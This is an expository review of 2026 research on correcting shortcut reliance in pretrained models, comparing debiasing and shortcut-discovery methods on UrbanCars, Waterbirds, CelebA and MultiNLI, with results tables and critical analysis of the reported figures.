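Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested these methods on frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 features from UrbanCars, which has background and object shortcuts. A language model proposed the attributes in one set of runs, and an expert supplied the true ones in another. The table gives accuracy in the worst joint group, which is the lower of the two classes' accuracies on images where both the background and the object conflict with the label.

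| Correction | Source of the attribute names | Linear classifier | Zero-shot classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.7% | 0.0% |
| PRISM | Language model | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| PRISM | Expert | 17.7% | 30.7% |
| PRISM-mini | Language model | 11.3% | 6.5% |
| PRISM-mini | Expert | 21.0% | 9.7% |

Every correction in the table made the linear classifier worse. The percentages are consistent with a group of 62 images, of which the plain classifier got 24 right and RoboShot got 5. PRISM got 2 right with the language model's attributes and 11 with the true ones.

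The corrections did help zero-shot classification, which got none of these images right without them. Two other methods beat the plain linear classifier when classifying with prompts. FairerCLIP, which needs a person to name the attribute, reached 58.1%. SEM, which suppresses text features that seem unrelated to the class and needs no attribute name, reached 61.3%. But FairerCLIP fell to 8.1% with a linear classifier on its corrected features. The test is therefore strong evidence against the particular methods that rely on a language model's guesses, but it doesn't show that naming an attribute always hurts.

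### What supplying the true attributes isolates

Mertia and colleagues propose two causes for the poor results. One is that language models suggest cues that commonly occur together in the world and miss artefacts of how a dataset was built. The object in UrbanCars is such an artefact, because the benchmark's creators pasted it in.

The comparison with expert prompts changed only the attribute descriptions, so it isolates their effect. Better descriptions raised the linear classifier's accuracy by 14.5 points with PRISM and 9.7 with PRISM-mini, so poor descriptions were part of the problem. It is unclear why the language model's descriptions were poor. A lack of world knowledge does not fully explain it, because cows and fire hydrants are familiar associations with the country and the city.

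The other proposed cause is overlap between the two attributes' directions. Mertia and colleagues estimated both directions from text, left out the class component they share, and found a cosine similarity of 0.58. Removing only one direction would leave $\sqrt{1-0.58^2}\approx 81\%$ of the other's length. They suggest the classifier then relies on what remains.

This explanation doesn't fit PRISM-mini when both attributes are supplied. Its formula removes every combination of the supplied directions, however much they overlap. A residue could remain if images encode the background or object along directions that the text features miss, but the cosine of 0.58 doesn't measure whether they do.

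Loss of class information fits the results better. With the true attributes, PRISM's linear classifier scored 49.2% on the worse class with an atypical background and 45.2% on the worse class with an atypical object, compared with 68.5% and 65.3% for the plain classifier. If the correction had only moved the classifier from one shortcut to the other, one of these figures should have improved. Mertia and colleagues also mention a possible loss of class information, but they did not measure how much each projection removed.

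The direction of a correctly identified cue may still contain class information. In text classification, *UNMASK* used a method called LEACE to project out the directions of cues that it had already confirmed a model used. This lowered the accuracy of the language model BERT on MultiNLI by about 15 points.

The wording of the expert descriptions may have hurt PRISM's results. Vehicle type varies freely among the descriptions of each class, even though the car's body type is the core feature in UrbanCars. PRISM's loss pulls descriptions of the same class together, so it could have trained the projection to discard body type. Seven of the eight published examples call the vehicle only an "urban car" or "country car", and those words also describe the backgrounds. The wording can't explain PRISM-mini's results, because that version received only the attribute values.

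Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, try to avoid losing class information by learning class and spurious features in separate branches, each of which then filters out what the other represents. To find spurious attributes, the method splits images into concepts and selects those that most strongly influence a classifier trained on the biased data. If the strongest concept is the core feature, the method treats it as spurious and the separation protects the wrong information.

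### Separating similar images from different classes

Mertia and colleagues propose a method that uses no attribute names. It relies on the observation that two images from different classes can have very similar features because they share a shortcut:

1. Compare the frozen features of all training images, and collect the set $\mathcal P$ of pairs from different classes whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold.
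2. Collect a set $\mathcal Q$ of dissimilar pairs from the same class.
3. Learn a matrix $W$ that pushes the pairs in $\mathcal P$ apart and pulls the pairs in $\mathcal Q$ together.
4. Keep $W$ fixed and train a linear classifier on the transformed features.

If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between $Wx_i$ and $Wx_j$, the loss for $W$ is

$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal P}\max\{0,\ s_{ij}-m_{\text{push}}\}+\frac{1}{|\mathcal Q|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal Q}\max\{0,\ m_{\text{pull}}-s_{ij}\}.$$

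A pair stops affecting $W$ once its similarity reaches the margin $m_{\text{push}}$ or $m_{\text{pull}}$.

In UrbanCars, an urban car and a country car share a background type only if exactly one of their backgrounds is atypical. At 95% agreement, this happens in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of random pairs, and the same holds for the object. The selected pairs are very different from random pairs.

| Shared by the two images | All 16 million pairs | The 986 selected pairs |
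|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut | 81.9% | 5.2% |
| Background only | 8.6% | 35.2% |
| Object only | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| Both | 0.9% | 47.6% |

Of the selected pairs, 94.8% shared at least one shortcut. They shared the background more often (82.8%) than the object (59.7%). The attribute labels were used only to check the pairs after selection.

With a linear classifier, the method reached 81.18% accuracy in the worst joint group and 90.59% on the whole balanced test set, averaged over three runs. The main results table also gives 81.18% as the plain classifier's overall accuracy, which is probably a copying error. The supplement twice gives 83.87%, which corresponds to exactly 416 of 496 test images. The paper's stated gap of 45.16 points between overall and worst joint accuracy is also correct only with this higher figure.

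The figure 81.18% appears a third time in the table, as the method's worst joint accuracy with zero-shot classification. A single zero-shot run in the supplement scored only 66.13%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The result with the linear classifier is more consistent, since single runs reported elsewhere in the paper reached 83.87%.

Both parts of the loss contribute. In single runs, worst joint accuracy was 48.4% with only the push term and 6.5% with only the pull term. An invertible $W$ removes no information, so a new classifier could in principle undo it. The improvement presumably comes from enlarging useful directions, which lets the classifier use them without large weights.

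Changing the encoder helped almost as much as correcting CLIP. A plain linear classifier on features from DINOv3, an encoder trained only on images, reached 80.7% accuracy in the worst joint group. The learned map raised this to 83.9%, or two more images out of 62. With SigLIP, another image–text encoder, the map raised accuracy from 62.9% to 87.1%.

The method still needs class labels, and Mertia and colleagues chose its thresholds and margins on a validation split for each dataset. If they used the official, balanced split for UrbanCars, attribute information leaked into the choice.

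### When similar pairs share the core feature

A pair of similar images from different classes can also share the core feature. The labels may be wrong, or the classes may separate objects that look almost alike, such as the coupé and convertible versions of the Aston Martin in UrbanCars. If each object appears on its typical background, the background is one of the clearest differences between the images, so pushing the pair apart would make it more prominent in the features.

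The earlier example, in which either $u$ or $v$ could be the core feature, shows when this becomes a general problem. Suppose an encoder represents an image as $(\sqrt2\,u,\,v)$, where both features are 1 or −1. Two images that share only $u$ have a cosine similarity of 1/3, and two that share only $v$ have a similarity of −1/3. A threshold of zero therefore selects cross-class pairs that share $u$, with or without $v$. Pairs that share both features have identical representations, so $W$ can't separate them. The other pairs differ only in $v$, and $W$ separates them by making $v$ more prominent. This is the right correction if $u$ is the shortcut, but it strengthens the shortcut if $u$ is the core feature.

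The method thus relies on the encoder representing shared shortcuts more strongly than shared core features. Mertia and colleagues checked the composition of the selected pairs only on UrbanCars. The method also outperformed the plain linear classifier on Waterbirds, raising worst-group accuracy from 73.7% to 80.0%, and on two other single-shortcut benchmarks. As with EVaLS, reversing the roles of the two features would be a stricter test.

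### Tools that describe the shortcut

A learned matrix corrects the features without showing the developer what was wrong with them. Three tools from 2026 produce a description of the problem that a person can inspect.

| Source | Form of the account | Supervision still needed | Test by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UNMASK* | Rules that a program can run on text | Class labels, and language models that judge whether an edit keeps the meaning | Rewriting texts to remove the cue |
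| Vitry and colleagues | Image patches that activate a direction in the features | Class labels for held-out images, with enough errors among them | Suppressing the direction |
| Achara and colleagues | Maps of image regions | Class and attribute labels, and a balanced training set | Masking regions and rescaling features |

In *UNMASK*, a language model reads unlabelled examples and writes possible cues as executable rules, such as whether a sentence contains "never". The pipeline keeps the rules that predict a class in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier overpredicts that class when the cue is present but the true class is different. Finally, a language model rewrites texts to remove the cue while keeping their meaning, and the pipeline measures how much the predicted probability falls.

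On MultiNLI, this confirmed nine of ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a related language model. One rule, which matches pairs with "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, was strongly associated with contradiction in the data, but neither model depended on it.

The tool also ran on CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model classifies as toxic or not. Its ten rules covered six of the eight identities that human annotators had labelled, but missed "male" and "female". Last-layer retraining with groups from nine of these rules raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with a published figure of 70.1% for hand-labelled groups.

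Requiring each edit to keep the text's meaning separates shortcuts from core features. This requirement lets a language model supply outside knowledge that the training data lack. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. The tool cannot detect a style or topic that nobody can write as a rule. If several cues occur in the same text, the edits remove them together, so the measured effect is an upper bound for each cue.

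In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for shortcuts inside a frozen image classifier. They split its features for image patches into a small set of directions, which they call concepts. For each misclassified image in a held-out set, they compute the change in its features that would most directly reduce the loss. They treat a concept as a suspected shortcut for a class if this change adds the concept to images the model wrongly excluded from the class and removes it from images the model wrongly included.

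On Waterbirds, the suspicious concepts included vegetation and open water. Suppressing them raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. This control is good evidence that the method found directions that matter to worst-group accuracy. But Vitry and colleagues used the known shortcuts in Waterbirds and Colored MNIST to help set the cutoff for suspicious concepts, so choosing the cutoff took more supervision than searching for the concepts.

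On CelebA, the same settings raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%. Random suppression averaged 45.4% but varied too much for a firm comparison. None of the suspicious concepts matched gender closely, and one common concept showed blond hair, which is the core feature in this task. Vitry and colleagues suggest that this concept may represent the hair's length or shape.

On Colored MNIST, suppression lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the held-out data. Vitry and colleagues suspect that removing colour also removed information about the digit's shape. The same kind of damage may have affected PRISM on UrbanCars.

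In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) start from a known, labelled attribute. They compare heatmaps from three models: the one under examination, one that predicts the attribute, and one that predicts the class after training on balanced data. They count regions as evidence of the shortcut if the first two models emphasise them beyond what the balanced model explains. Clustering these maps shows whether the evidence appears in different places in different images. The "multiple shortcut groups" in the title are therefore spatial patterns linked to one labelled attribute, and the method doesn't search for unsuspected attributes.

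Masking the shortcut regions reduced the accuracy gap between subgroups on chest X-rays but increased it on Waterbirds, where overall accuracy barely changed. Masking can make an image unlike the training data, so Achara and colleagues don't treat these tests as conclusive. Suppressing shortcut regions and strengthening task regions inside the network generally reduced the gaps.

Clustering heatmaps without attribute labels is harder when few images contradict the shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used an earlier clustering method, SpRAy, to create group labels for several debiasing methods. SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and very small minority groups. The validation sets also had too few minority examples to choose models and settings reliably.
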